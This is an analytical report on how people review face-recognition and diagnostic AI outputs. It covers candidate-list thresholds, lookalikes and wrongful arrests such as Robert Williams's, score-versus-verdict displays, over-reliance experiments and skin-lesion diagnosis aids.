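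The weakest assumption is that a false match rate measured elsewhere applies to this probe and gallery. Edakoth and colleagues set their thresholds on clear, passport-style photographs, but a police probe may be a blurred still. Relatives can also cause false matches. NIST found that an identical twin often scores above even strict thresholds and would typically appear first or second on an investigator's list.

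The 4.7% is an average over all the candidates, and the first candidate is much more likely to be right than the rest. In NIST's tests on good police photographs, the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.31% of searches of a gallery of 12 million people, barely more than the 0.26% for a gallery of 640,000. So in the example, the first candidate is right almost half the time, while the others are almost never right.

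A larger gallery of photos does harm mainly when the right person isn't in it, because the first candidate is then the best lookalike among more people. An investigator can't tell from the candidate list whether the right person was in the gallery.

A stricter threshold would remove most of the wrong candidates. NIST calculated that, in a gallery of 26.1 million photographs, the false match rate has to be about one in 10 billion to limit wrong candidates to one in 400 searches for people who are not in the gallery. With a false match rate of one in 100,000, the same gallery would return about 261 wrong candidates per search.

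But strict thresholds discard right candidates with weak scores, especially when the photographs are poor. NIST tested eight algorithms from 2018 on press and amateur photographs. With a threshold that let false candidates through in one search in 100, the algorithms missed 31% to 38% of the people they should have found. With no threshold, they failed to rank the right person first in only 3% to 9% of searches. Newer algorithms do better, but the trade-off explains why NIST describes investigative searches as having a threshold of zero and a fixed number of candidates. If the right person isn't in the database, such a search still returns a full list of candidates, all of them wrong.

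### Eight faces from a million passports

Australian passport staff use face searches to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the first published test of how well people judge the candidate lists from such a working system. The screen showed an applicant's photograph above eight candidates, which commercial software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. Participants had to select the matching face or say that it was not there.

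In half the lists, the researchers had replaced the lowest-scoring of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. They put the candidates in random order, so position could not help or mislead anyone. Three groups took the main test, with 18 seconds per list:

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport staff who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
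| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff and the untrained group, but wouldn't have caught any fraud. The time limit can't explain much of this, because students in an earlier experiment had no limit per list and still got only 39% to 45% right, depending on the applicant's age. Years in the job made no detectable difference. Individual passport officers ranged from 20% to 85% correct, which suggests a passport office would gain more from testing its staff than from relying on their experience.

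The examiners did better mainly because they chose fewer wrong faces. They missed about as many true matches as everyone else. The 69% is a rough figure because it comes from only seven examiners, and the study can't show whether training, feedback or natural talent produced it.

The results suggest that the large gallery was one source of the difficulty. Another was that photographs of the same person were often taken many years apart, but people also made many mistakes on lists that did not contain the applicant at all, which ageing can't explain. White and colleagues concluded that the software's lookalikes were more confusable than the ones researchers had picked by hand from small collections in earlier studies.

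Surprisingly, participants were more accurate on non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than on Caucasian ones (48.1%), although people usually find faces of another race harder to match. White and colleagues suggest this may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so a search for a Caucasian face had a larger pool of lookalikes to draw on. They did not set out to test this explanation, but it fits the expectation that a larger gallery will contain more close lookalikes.

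The algorithm in that experiment predates deep learning. In 2024 Clothier and colleagues compared candidate lists from an older algorithm with lists from a newer one. People did worse with the newer algorithm, according to the summary in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026). They picked the right person less often when that person was on the list, and wrongly picked someone more often when the person was absent. An older algorithm's mistakes include faces that a person can dismiss at a glance, and a better algorithm replaces those with closer lookalikes.

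A police force may still be better off replacing its old software, because a newer algorithm also puts the right person on the list more often. If an old system lists the right person in 80% of searches and reviewers then pick them 60% of the time, the force finds 48% of the people it could find. With a new system that lists the right person in 97% of searches, the force would find fewer people only if the reviewers' success rate fell below about 49%. Lookalikes that are harder to tell apart mostly harm innocent people, in searches where the right person is missing.

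### Longer lists

A reviewer can also look further down the list for a match that the software ranked low. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested how this affects accuracy, using lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. Lists of 100 led to more wrong picks, fewer right ones, lower confidence and slower answers, among both inexperienced people and experienced reviewers.

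Quick answers were more often right than slow ones, the reverse of the main pattern among the fingerprint examiners. Heyer and colleagues think that people who recognise the right face do so quickly, and that those who don't find it eventually guess. If so, slow answers result from failed searches through the list, and telling reviewers to hurry would not help.

When the photographs are good, a longer candidate list can add very few correct matches. In NIST's figures for a gallery of 12 million people with one recent photograph each, one leading algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.31% of searches and failed to put them anywhere in the top 50 in 0.25%. For another, the figures were 0.52% and 0.21%. Over 10,000 searches for people in the gallery, extending the list from one face to 50 would find 6 more of them with the first algorithm and 31 more with the second, but would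 add about 490,000 wrong faces in either case. When the photographs are poor, the right person appears further down the list, so a longer list is more useful, but reviewers also find it harder to reject a lookalike.

### Errors that people share with the software

A reviewer is a useful check on the software only if the two make different mistakes. In an experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the different-person pairs in the software's lowest band of scores and 21% of those in its highest. If human errors were unrelated to the software's errors, the share would have been the same in every band.

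Each participant judged 12 pairs, nine of which showed different people, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different", which lowers the error rates. An officer who treats uncertain cases as leads would pursue more of the pairs that show different people.

Edakoth and colleagues found that people caught 91.5% of the wrong pairs in the lowest band and 79% in the highest. Detection fell by about a seventh, while errors more than doubled. In their discussion, they overstate the drop, writing that detection of false matches fell by more than half at the strictest setting.

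The finding can sound like an argument against strict thresholds, but a strict threshold removes far more errors than the weaker review lets back in. The table applies the results to one search of a million photographs. The middle error rate comes from the reported d′ of 1.70:

| False match rates that bound the band | Wrong candidates in the band | Share that people wrongly accept | Wrong candidates left after review |
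|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 8.5% | 77 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 9 | 21% | 2 |

A reviewer accepts nearly 90 wrong candidates with a threshold of one in 1,000, but only two or three with one in 100,000. Those few are more convincing, and they still outnumber the right answers. Reviewers in the experiment recognised 67% of true matches, so the number of right candidates per search falls from 0.495 to 0.33 after review. If reviewers also accept 21% of the ten wrong candidates, the right person makes up about 14% of the accepted candidates, compared with 5% before review.

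Trained examiners would probably do better than that. The researchers also chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so their error rates are somewhat pessimistic. On the other hand, all their photographs were clear and posed, and they found their lookalikes among about 2,000 people, while a national gallery has closer lookalikes.

Edakoth and colleagues also found that reviewers did worse with some algorithms than with others. In the highest band, d′ ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across four commercial products of similar accuracy, which corresponds to wrongly accepting about 29% of pairs for the worst product and 17% for the best. The researchers recommend that buyers consider how well people can catch a product's mistakes. This is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four products is thin. Each contributed only three different-person pairs to the band, so even with about 200 reviewers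 per product, one pair of unusually similar strangers could change a product's result a lot.

People and software make some different errors. In 2018, researchers from NIST and three universities found that combining human and computer judgements gave the most accurate results, according to UNSW (2018), one of the universities. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that the students tested made errors on more than 30% of the face pairs on average, and professional groups on less than 10%.

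That success is compatible with the results of Edakoth and colleagues because the tasks differ. When a person and an algorithm each rate every pair independently, the person can correct mistakes on all kinds of faces. A reviewer who checks search results sees only pairs the algorithm has already found similar, so the search has removed most of the pairs a human could easily have told apart.

The reviewers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues judged the faces without knowing the scores. In the experiment with three robbery candidates, randomly assigned scores raised people's ratings of resemblance, so showing the highest score beside the best lookalike could make that face even harder to reject.

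### From the candidate list to the witness

After a face search produces a suspect, police often show a witness that person's photograph in a lineup with fillers, who are people known to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, this looks like independent confirmation. Argueta and colleagues tested whether it is, using police photographs of Black men and 104 participants from the University of Notre Dame.

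A participant studied one man's photograph and then sorted eight others into those that showed him and those that did not, repeating this until the piles were right. After a minute's break, the participant saw the lineup of six photographs, one at a time and in random order, and for each one said yes or no and then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The photographs showed no score or rank.

Some lineups contained the man himself. In the others, his place went to the highest-scoring wrong candidate from a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. The five fillers for each man stayed the same:

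| Suspect in the lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Confidence of those who picked anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.46 |
| Lookalike from 500 | 8.17% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.80 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 | 8.65% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.44 |
| Lookalike from 24,000 | 20.19% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.18 |

Participants picked the lookalike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as those from the two smaller galleries, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 against the gallery of 500). They also picked it 2.4 times as often as the average filler, compared with about 1.3 times for the lookalikes from the smaller galleries.

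However, going from 500 to 5,000 photographs made almost no difference, so the whole effect comes from the step up to the largest gallery, which differed in more than size. Its photographs came from a later release of the collection, and the researchers tested it in a separate phase of the experiment, with six suspects, two of them new.

The software's average cosine similarity between suspect and lookalike also rose oddly, from 0.18 to 0.25 when the gallery grew tenfold, and then to 0.41 when it grew only another fivefold. Labelling errors or a few exceptional lookalikes could explain this. NIST lists the same person appearing under two identities as one source of very high scores between supposedly different people. A participant who picked such a man would have been marked wrong despite correctly identifying the suspect.

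The choice of fillers also matters. Argueta and colleagues took them from the 21st to 25th most similar men in the gallery of 5,000. The best lookalike among 500 men is, on average, about as close as the tenth best among 5,000, so the suspect from the gallery of 500 resembled the culprit only slightly more than the fillers did. The suspect from the gallery of 24,000 resembled him much more than they did. Police could narrow this gap by choosing fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does. This would spread mistaken picks over people in no danger of arrest, but it would also make a guilty suspect harder to pick out.

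Argueta and colleagues write that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but average confidence fell from 5.80 to 5.44 and then rose to 6.18 as the galleries grew. Confidence with the largest gallery differed detectably from confidence with the middle one (p = 0.012) but not with the smallest (p = 0.205), and a standard correction for the six comparisons they made would raise the 0.012 to about 0.07. The averages also include everyone who picked someone. With the largest gallery, two-thirds of those people picked a filler, so the averages don't show how sure people were about the lookalike.

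The selection rates show more clearly what a pick means for a detective. Participants picked the right man 54.9% of the time and the lookalike from the smallest gallery 8.17% of the time, so a pick was 6.7 times as likely if the suspect was the right man. With the largest gallery, it was only 2.7 times as likely. If a suspect has a 50% chance of being the right man before the pick, the pick raises that chance to 87% with the smallest gallery and 73% with the largest. If the chance starts at 5%, a pick with the largest gallery raises it to about 12%.

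Police searches often cover millions of photographs, and Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger there. That seems likely, but the experiment stopped at 24,000, so it can't show how much stronger. A human examiner usually chooses the suspect from the software's top candidates. The examiner will remove some poor matches, but the face that remains has passed both the software's ranking and a person's judgment, so it may be even harder for a witness to reject.

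### The arrest of Robert Williams

Robert Williams was arrested over the theft of five watches from the retailer Shinola in October 2018, according to court papers published by the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation whose lawyers represented him. In March 2019, Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner with the Michigan State Police, searched for the man in the surveillance footage. The gallery she searched held about 49 million photographs, according to Argueta and colleagues.

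Coulson described the procedure in the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2024). A search of the state's database of driving licence and police photographs returned either 243 faces or none. Coulson went through the faces one at a time, comparing features such as the eyes, nose, mouth and ears, and did not usually go through the whole list. For a very clear probe image, the right person was usually in the top 25, and for a poorer one Coulson would go up to about 150. Only comparisons that produced a lead went into a written report.

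According to Argueta and colleagues, Coulson selected the ninth face. It was an old driving licence photograph of Williams, who was not the thief. In the deposition, Coulson objected to the word "identified" and called the result an investigative lead. But the caution attached to a lead is easily lost as the lead passes from one person to the next. The examiner had 243 faces to choose from, the detective received one name, and the witness saw six photographs and picked Williams.

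An examiner who stops at the first convincing face is more likely to make a mistake on a long list. If each judgement were independent, an examiner who wrongly accepts only 2% of lookalikes would accept at least one in 40% of lists of 25 and in 95% of lists of 150. The true figures should be lower, because faces further down the list resemble the probe less. Even so, when the right person is missing, each additional face only adds another chance of a mistake.

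Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests, including Williams's, in which a witness picked the wrong person after a face search. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, admitting no liability but agreeing to enforce a new police directive on face recognition (ACLU, *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement*, 2024). According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search or a lineup that directly follows one. They also need independent and reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold such a lineup. The department now rarely runs face searches. BridgeDetroit reported nine in one year, only one of which produced a lead.

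Indiana has put a similar rule into law. If police found the suspect through face recognition, they "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025) gives the law's effective date as July 1, 2025, though Argueta and colleagues date it to 2026.

According to the Innocence Project's *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*, the law also requires police to tell the witness that the suspect may not be in the lineup and to record how confident the witness is. The fillers must fit the witness's description, and the suspect must not noticeably stand out from them.

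The rule about fillers would not have prevented the errors in the Notre Dame experiment. The lookalikes resembled the fillers about equally at every gallery size, with average similarities of 0.14, 0.12 and 0.15, so an officer checking whether the suspect stood out would have had no more reason to object to a lineup from the largest gallery than to one from the smallest. The suspect's resemblance to the culprit did change with gallery size, but an officer who has never had a clear view of the culprit can't check that.

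Requiring other evidence helps because it changes the odds before the witness sees anything. Suppose a suspect starts at 5% and phone records place him near the shop, which is ten times as likely if he is the thief as if he isn't. The records raise the probability to 34%, and a witness's pick then raises it to 59%. Without the records, the same pick would raise it only to one in eight. Evidence about appearance, such as a similar build or beard, would add much less, because the search has already selected the suspect for looking like the person in the footage.

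## Matching two faces: a similarity score or a verdict

In a candidate list, the order, scores and faces all change together, so it is hard to tell how a score affects people's choices. Officers who check passports have a simpler choice because they compare one photograph with one face and decide whether the two match. Experimenters can show the same two images to different people and vary only whether the software displays a verdict ("match"), a similarity score, both or neither. If they assign people to the displays at random, they can attribute differences in the answers to the display.

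### One pair, several possible numbers

Even for a single pair of images, the designer has to choose which number to show. Mueller and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the threshold moved from 0.30 to 0.50, and a raw score of 0.65 became 0.75. The conversion was steeper below the threshold, because a shorter range of raw scores had to fill the lower half of the scale. A pair 0.1 above the raw threshold therefore appeared as 0.57, which is 0.07 above the new threshold, while a pair 0.1 below the raw threshold appeared as 0.375, which is 0.125 below the new one. The second pair looks like the firmer decision, even though both raw scores are equally close to the threshold.

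Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design‑related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a simpler conversion. Their openly available model, FaceNet, gives each pair a distance from 0 to 1 and classifies pairs above 0.40 as mismatches. The researchers subtracted the distance from one and showed the result as a percentage, so a distance of 0.75 became a similarity of 25% and the threshold became 60%. A pair at 55% is therefore a mismatch, although many people would read 55% as meaning that a match is more likely than not. Mueller and colleagues' conversion would have shown the same pair as 46%.

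In a second series of experiments, *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told participants that pairs above 60% counted as a match. The procedure in the first paper doesn't mention telling participants a cutoff, and without one a person can't know that 62% is borderline. Neither team compared its scale with another.

### The pull of a verdict

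Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested verdicts without scores. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another person. Each pair had the label "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, which separates the effect of a wrong label from the difficulty of the pair.

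| Label | True matches accepted | Mismatches accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in sensitivity could be due to chance, but the criterion shifted with the label. Earlier researchers had suggested that labels distract people from the faces, which should have lowered sensitivity. Howard and colleagues concluded instead that volunteers saw the faces just as well but needed less resemblance to answer "same" when the label read "same". The label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers distrusted other people (18%) than computers (8%).

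If half the pairs are true matches, these rates imply an accuracy of about 75% without a label, 77.5% with a correct label and 70.5% with a wrong one. When the labels come from an accurate system, the same shift also raises measured sensitivity (d′), because people lean towards "match" mostly on true matches and towards "no match" mostly on mismatches. A higher d′ with an accurate system therefore doesn't show that people have become better at comparing faces.

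Verdicts influence people more when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the task with a mask digitally added to one face in each pair. The gap in criterion between the two labels grew from 0.21 to 0.45, but people felt no less certain of their answers. In a second study, also with masks, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm was right 95% of the time and others that it was right 65% of the time. The gap was 0.25 for the first group and 0.16 for the second, although the labels were right only half the time for both. Both gaps were smaller than 0.45, so mentioning that the algorithm makes errors may weaken its influence, but this compares two separate studies, and only the drop to 0.16 was statistically clear.

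### A score or a verdict from an accurate system

We can learn little from random labels about how people treat a system that deserves their trust. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) used scores from a real system. It classified all 168 face pairs correctly, so they created errors by reversing its verdict on the pairs closest to its threshold, where a real system is most likely to fail. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then 84 with the system's verdicts, two of which were wrong. They knew that the system was right 97.6% of the time.

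| Display | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help | d′ alone | d′ with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 75.5% | 83.5% | 1.67 | 2.34 |
| Verdict and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 1.63 | 2.52 |

Carragher and Hancock predicted that adding the score would make the gain smaller. The gain was slightly larger with the score, but Mueller and colleagues summarise the comparison as showing that the score added no benefit.

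Both groups' accuracy remained far below the system's 97.6%. Participants who saw only verdicts must have overruled between 14% and 17% of the correct ones, depending on how many wrong ones they caught. This lowered their accuracy by more than the 2.4 points they could have gained by catching every error.

They also caught few errors. On the pairs with wrong verdicts, accuracy fell by 5 points for true matches and 15 for mismatches, although each figure comes from only two pairs. In a later experiment, Carragher and Hancock put the errors on pairs that people judge correctly more than 89% of the time, and participants still often failed to correct them. This counts against the idea that people will correct software when its mistakes look obvious. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found the same shortfall for the average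 participant, but a relatively skilled subgroup gained from working with the system.

Mueller and colleagues compared a score with a verdict under conditions closer to a border check. Only 16 of their 160 pairs (10%) were mismatches, and participants knew roughly what share to expect. One group of 54 Londoners saw the rescaled score and knew the threshold was 0.5. Another group of 56 saw "match" or "mismatch". For each pair, participants first answered alone, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", and then answered again while seeing the system's output. The system made no errors on these pairs, and the researchers told participants it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier ones.

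Both groups improved by a similar amount, and their sensitivity did not differ detectably (p = 0.75). However, the verdict group was more inclined to answer "match" (p = 0.003), even in their first answer on each pair, before they saw the verdict. This tendency developed quickly and then levelled off, as if people had learned to expect another "match". It developed more slowly in the score group.

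It is less clear that the verdicts caused the lean. Mueller and colleagues also tested 111 people who had no system, and these people leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict group did in its unaided answers. Rare mismatches produce this lean anyway, so verdicts may have added nothing to it, while scores may have reduced it. The researchers also did not assign people at random to the score and verdict groups, which took part in separate, consecutive experiments.

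Leaning towards "match" is also how to be right most often when nine pairs in ten match. For a person with a sensitivity of 1.5, the most accurate criterion is:

c = ln(0.1/0.9) / 1.5 = −1.46

This person is right on 91% of pairs, compared with 77% for someone with the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0. But they accept 76% of the mismatches instead of 23%. For a border agency that worries more about impostors than delays, the score group's weaker lean is therefore an advantage, even though overall accuracy was similar.

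Scores also affected people's certainty. In the score group, participants moved further towards the system's answer when the score was far from the threshold than when it was close. The correlation between a pair's score and the change in people's ratings was 0.68 for true matches and 0.63 for mismatches. In the verdict group it was close to zero, since nothing on the screen distinguished a clear case from a borderline one. Mueller and colleagues call the verdict group relatively overconfident about borderline pairs. The group's extra certainty was justified on this set of images because the system was right about the borderline pairs too. The criticism applies to systems that make mistakes near their threshold.

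The system in this experiment was always correct, so the experiment couldn't test over-reliance: people never had a wrong answer to follow. Anyone who always followed the system would have scored 100%, but nobody did. Every error people still made after seeing its output was under-reliance, even accepting an impostor, because the system had correctly indicated a mismatch. The experiment therefore can't show whether a score helps people notice a wrong verdict.

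### Scores beside wrong verdicts

Kokje and colleagues kept their system's real mistakes, and it was right on about 93% of pairs. The photographs showed white and Arab men, and the two pictures of each man were taken minutes apart, so the task was easier than comparing a face with an old passport photo.

Their first experiment tested how people use a system's verdicts when told how accurate it is. Each of 94 participants judged one block of face pairs without help and three with the system's verdicts. The system was the same in all three blocks, but the researchers said it was 95% accurate in one and 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure in the third. Participants did better with the verdicts than without help when they were told 95% or given no figure, but not detectably better when they were told 70% (p = 0.056).

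In the third experiment, 75 participants saw a verdict alone in half of the trials and a verdict with a similarity rating in the other half. The table shows the accuracy that the researchers' regressions imply for a typical participant and pair:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, "95% accurate" | 95% | 73% |
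| Verdict, "70% accurate" | 94% | 79% |
| Verdict, no accuracy given | 95% | 80% |
| Verdict alone (third experiment) | 96% | 70% |
| Verdict and similarity rating (third experiment) | 97% | 64% |

The first three rows fit the result from Barragan and colleagues, since people who believed the system was 95% accurate rejected fewer of its errors. But only 14 pairs had wrong verdicts, and the direct comparisons between the three blocks were not statistically significant. Carragher and Hancock's participants also relied more on an accurate system than on a poor one without knowing how accurate either was, so people can partly work out a system's accuracy for themselves.

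Adding the similarity rating raised overall accuracy by only 1.13%. The gain came entirely from pairs where the verdict was right (p < 0.001). Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was slightly lower with the rating, though this could be chance (p = 0.102). The rating multiplied the odds of rejecting a wrong verdict by about 0.73, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to 1.06, so any benefit on these images is probably small. Each participant saw only 12 wrong verdicts, six with a rating and six without, so other images could give a different result.

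The rating also made participants more certain. They chose "definite" more often and "likely" less often, by about the same amount whether the verdict was right or wrong. Greater certainty about wrong verdicts may do harm later, for example if an officer's certainty decides whether anyone else checks the verdict. Participants did not report feeling more confident when asked at the end of each block, so they may not have noticed the change.

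The second experiment gave 78 participants verdicts without scores in three blocks, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. Participants were not told these proportions. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between blocks, but participants leaned towards "match" in the two blocks with few mismatches and hardly at all in the 50% block. This supports the suspicion that the rarity of mismatches, rather than the verdicts, causes most of the lean. Depending on the block, a typical participant was right on 92% to 94% of pairs when the verdict was right, and on 64% to 77% when it was wrong. The second range comes from only three wrong verdicts per block, and the 10% and 5% blocks contained only four and two mismatches, so a few unusually hard faces could have changed the results.

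Kokje and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy on wrong verdicts, which was 19.3% in the first experiment and 29.2% in the third, as a sign of substantial over-reliance. Wrong verdicts do mislead people, but by less than these drops suggest, because the pairs that a system gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. In one experiment in Kokje and colleagues' second paper, participants answered before seeing any verdict, and they were right on 89% of the pairs that the system got right and 74% of those it got wrong, a gap of 15 points without any advice. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, where the same pairs carried both labels, accuracy differed by only about 7 points between right and wrong labels.

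### Verdicts and ratings on request

Software could also let people judge the faces first and then decide whether they want help. Kokje and colleagues tried this with 80 participants, who saw the verdict automatically on half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They pressed the key on 26.5% of the pairs that required it.

Overall accuracy was about the same either way. With the verdict on request, a typical participant's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 94.9% on pairs that the system got right, and rose from about 70% to 77% on pairs that it got wrong. The loss was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the gain, though larger, was not significant. The loss and gain nearly cancelled out because the system was right much more often than it was wrong.

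Participants usually followed a verdict they had asked for, and they did so more often than when the verdict appeared automatically. Following it is sensible for someone who can't decide, but it doesn't protect them from a wrong verdict. Participants avoided the system's errors mainly on the pairs where they hadn't asked for a verdict.

Similarity ratings on request had a different effect. In the next experiment, 77 participants always saw the verdict, and on half of the pairs they could press a key to see the rating as well. They pressed it on only 12.6% of those pairs, and agreed with the system less often when they did. Kokje and colleagues think people asked for a verdict when they were undecided and for a rating when they already doubted the verdict.

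The researchers write in their abstract that ratings on request "reduced overreliance on AI" compared with ratings that appeared automatically, but their results give this little support. Being able to request a rating did not detectably change overall accuracy. For wrong verdicts, average accuracy was highest when people had asked for the rating, but the difference was not significant. It disappears in the researchers' regression, which accounts for differences between people and between pairs of faces, and where the odds of a right answer were slightly lower than with an automatic rating (0.92 times). For right verdicts, answers were clearly less accurate when people had asked for the rating.

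People chose when to ask for the rating, so the experiment can't show that seeing it made them follow the system less. They may have been about to reject the verdict anyway. They asked more often when the verdict was wrong (19.9% of the time) than when it was right (12.0%). But wrong verdicts were rare, so the verdict was still right about 88% of the time when someone asked. A person who rejects every verdict they are suspicious enough to ask about will therefore mostly reject right ones.

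### A verdict only after disagreement

In their last experiment, Kokje and colleagues took the choice away from users. The 86 participants judged a third of the pairs on their own and a third with the verdict beside the faces. In a new procedure used for the remaining third, they answered first, and if the verdict contradicted their answer, they saw it and answered again. They knew that a contradiction did not necessarily mean they were wrong.

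The percentages that the researchers report can be turned into accuracy on right and wrong verdicts:

| | Verdict beside the faces | Verdict only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the system was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Accuracy when the system was wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The system alone was right on 92.5% of pairs. The new procedure narrowly met the break-even condition, which the ordinary display narrowly missed, but their overall accuracy did not differ detectably. The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant.

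The pattern in the table follows from the procedure. There are only two possible answers, so when a person and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. A contradiction can therefore only help when the system is right and only do harm when it is wrong. People who make the same mistake as the system get no warning.

The system was right in about 64% of the disagreements, far below its overall 92.5%, because people were already right on most pairs. Participants handled the disagreements quite well, switching in 59% of the cases where the system was right and only 16% of those where it was wrong. This gives a RAIR of 0.59 and an RSR of 0.84. In the experiment with the made-up bone disease, the median RAIR was similar, but the median RSR was 0.42 or lower. People may find it easier to stick with their own judgement of two faces than with a diagnosis they have only just learned to make.

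Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance fell from 2.12% of all decisions with the ordinary display to 0.9% with the new procedure, but the two figures measure different things. The 2.12% includes every decision that agreed with a wrong verdict, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone, while the 0.9% includes only decisions in which the person gave up a right answer. Under the new procedure, another 1.92% of decisions matched a wrong verdict from the start, without the person ever seeing it. In total, 2.82% of final answers under the new procedure agreed with the system's errors, more than with the ordinary display, as the researchers also point out.

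Whether the procedure is worth using therefore depends on which errors matter most. It reduced how often people rejected correct verdicts, which made up most of the mistakes. But if the software often accepts impostors, an officer who makes the same mistake gets no reason to look again.

### Whether to show the score every time

Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the similarity score. They base this on the weaker tendency to answer "match" and on how users' certainty followed the score. But Kokje and colleagues found that a score made people more certain without helping them reject errors, which is hard to reconcile with always showing it.

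Mueller and colleagues compared showing people a score with showing them a verdict, while Kokje and colleagues added a score to a verdict. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score alone makes people weigh the evidence, whereas a score beside a verdict looks like support for it. This is plausible, but the explanation fails if the score group in the earlier study also saw a verdict. The procedure that Mueller and colleagues describe shows only a score, yet their introduction mentions scores alongside a verdict. No experiment covered here has compared a score, a verdict and the two together on the same images with a system that makes mistakes.

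The score contains information that people could use, because FaceNet's errors clustered near its threshold and borderline verdicts were therefore the most likely to be wrong. Participants in the first series were not more sceptical of these verdicts, perhaps because they did not know where the threshold was. Ratings also did not help participants in the second series reject errors, even though they did know the threshold.

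A border agency that is mainly worried about impostors has some reason to replace the verdict with a score and a clearly marked threshold. The evidence is one comparison without random assignment, so the agency should test the change on its own officers first. The agency has little reason to expect that showing a score next to the verdict will help officers catch the system's mistakes.

Kokje and colleagues also raise the possibility of sending people only the cases the system is uncertain about. The software would then use the score's distance from the threshold to select those cases, so officers would not have to interpret it themselves. But these pairs are also the hardest for people, so the arrangement would help only if officers judged them more accurately than the system did.

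## Diagnosis: several probabilities, one probability or similar images

A doctor diagnosing a dark spot on someone's skin has many possible answers, unlike an officer comparing two faces, who has only two. Software can give each diagnosis its own probability, give a single probability of cancer, or show pictures of similar spots with known diagnoses. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared these displays using a single model, so differences in model quality can't explain its results.

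### One skin model, three ways to show its output

The model sorted photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Three count as malignant, including melanoma, and four as benign, including ordinary moles. The researchers recruited 302 people from 41 countries, of whom 169 were dermatologists, 77 were dermatology trainees and 38 were general practitioners. Each test had 28 photographs, four for each diagnosis. Participants diagnosed each photograph without help, then again after seeing one of the displays. For comparison, some photographs came with the votes of earlier human raters instead of the model's output.

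| Display | What participants saw | Average time to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several probabilities | A probability for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| One probability | The probability that the lesion was malignant | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Similar images | The four most similar photographs for each diagnosis | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
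| Human votes | How often earlier raters chose each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Improved |

Participants got a second look at the photograph with every display, so the second look alone can't explain the 13-point gain. The human votes helped too. They also gave a number for each of the seven options, but the numbers came from people instead of a model.

Doctors who saw the AI model's probabilities were about as accurate as the model alone, at 77.0% compared with 77.7%. The model's figure is its average accuracy across the seven diagnoses, which is the fair benchmark because each test contained equal numbers of every diagnosis. The abstract reports that support from good AI made diagnosis more accurate than either the AI or physicians alone, but these results don't show that a single doctor with the AI did better than the AI alone. A formula that averaged the model's probabilities with the votes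 of three to five people did beat the model, with 81.0% accuracy compared with the model's 76.9% on the same images.

Many studies don't allow this comparison. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 also reported how the AI did alone.

### A number that doesn't match the options

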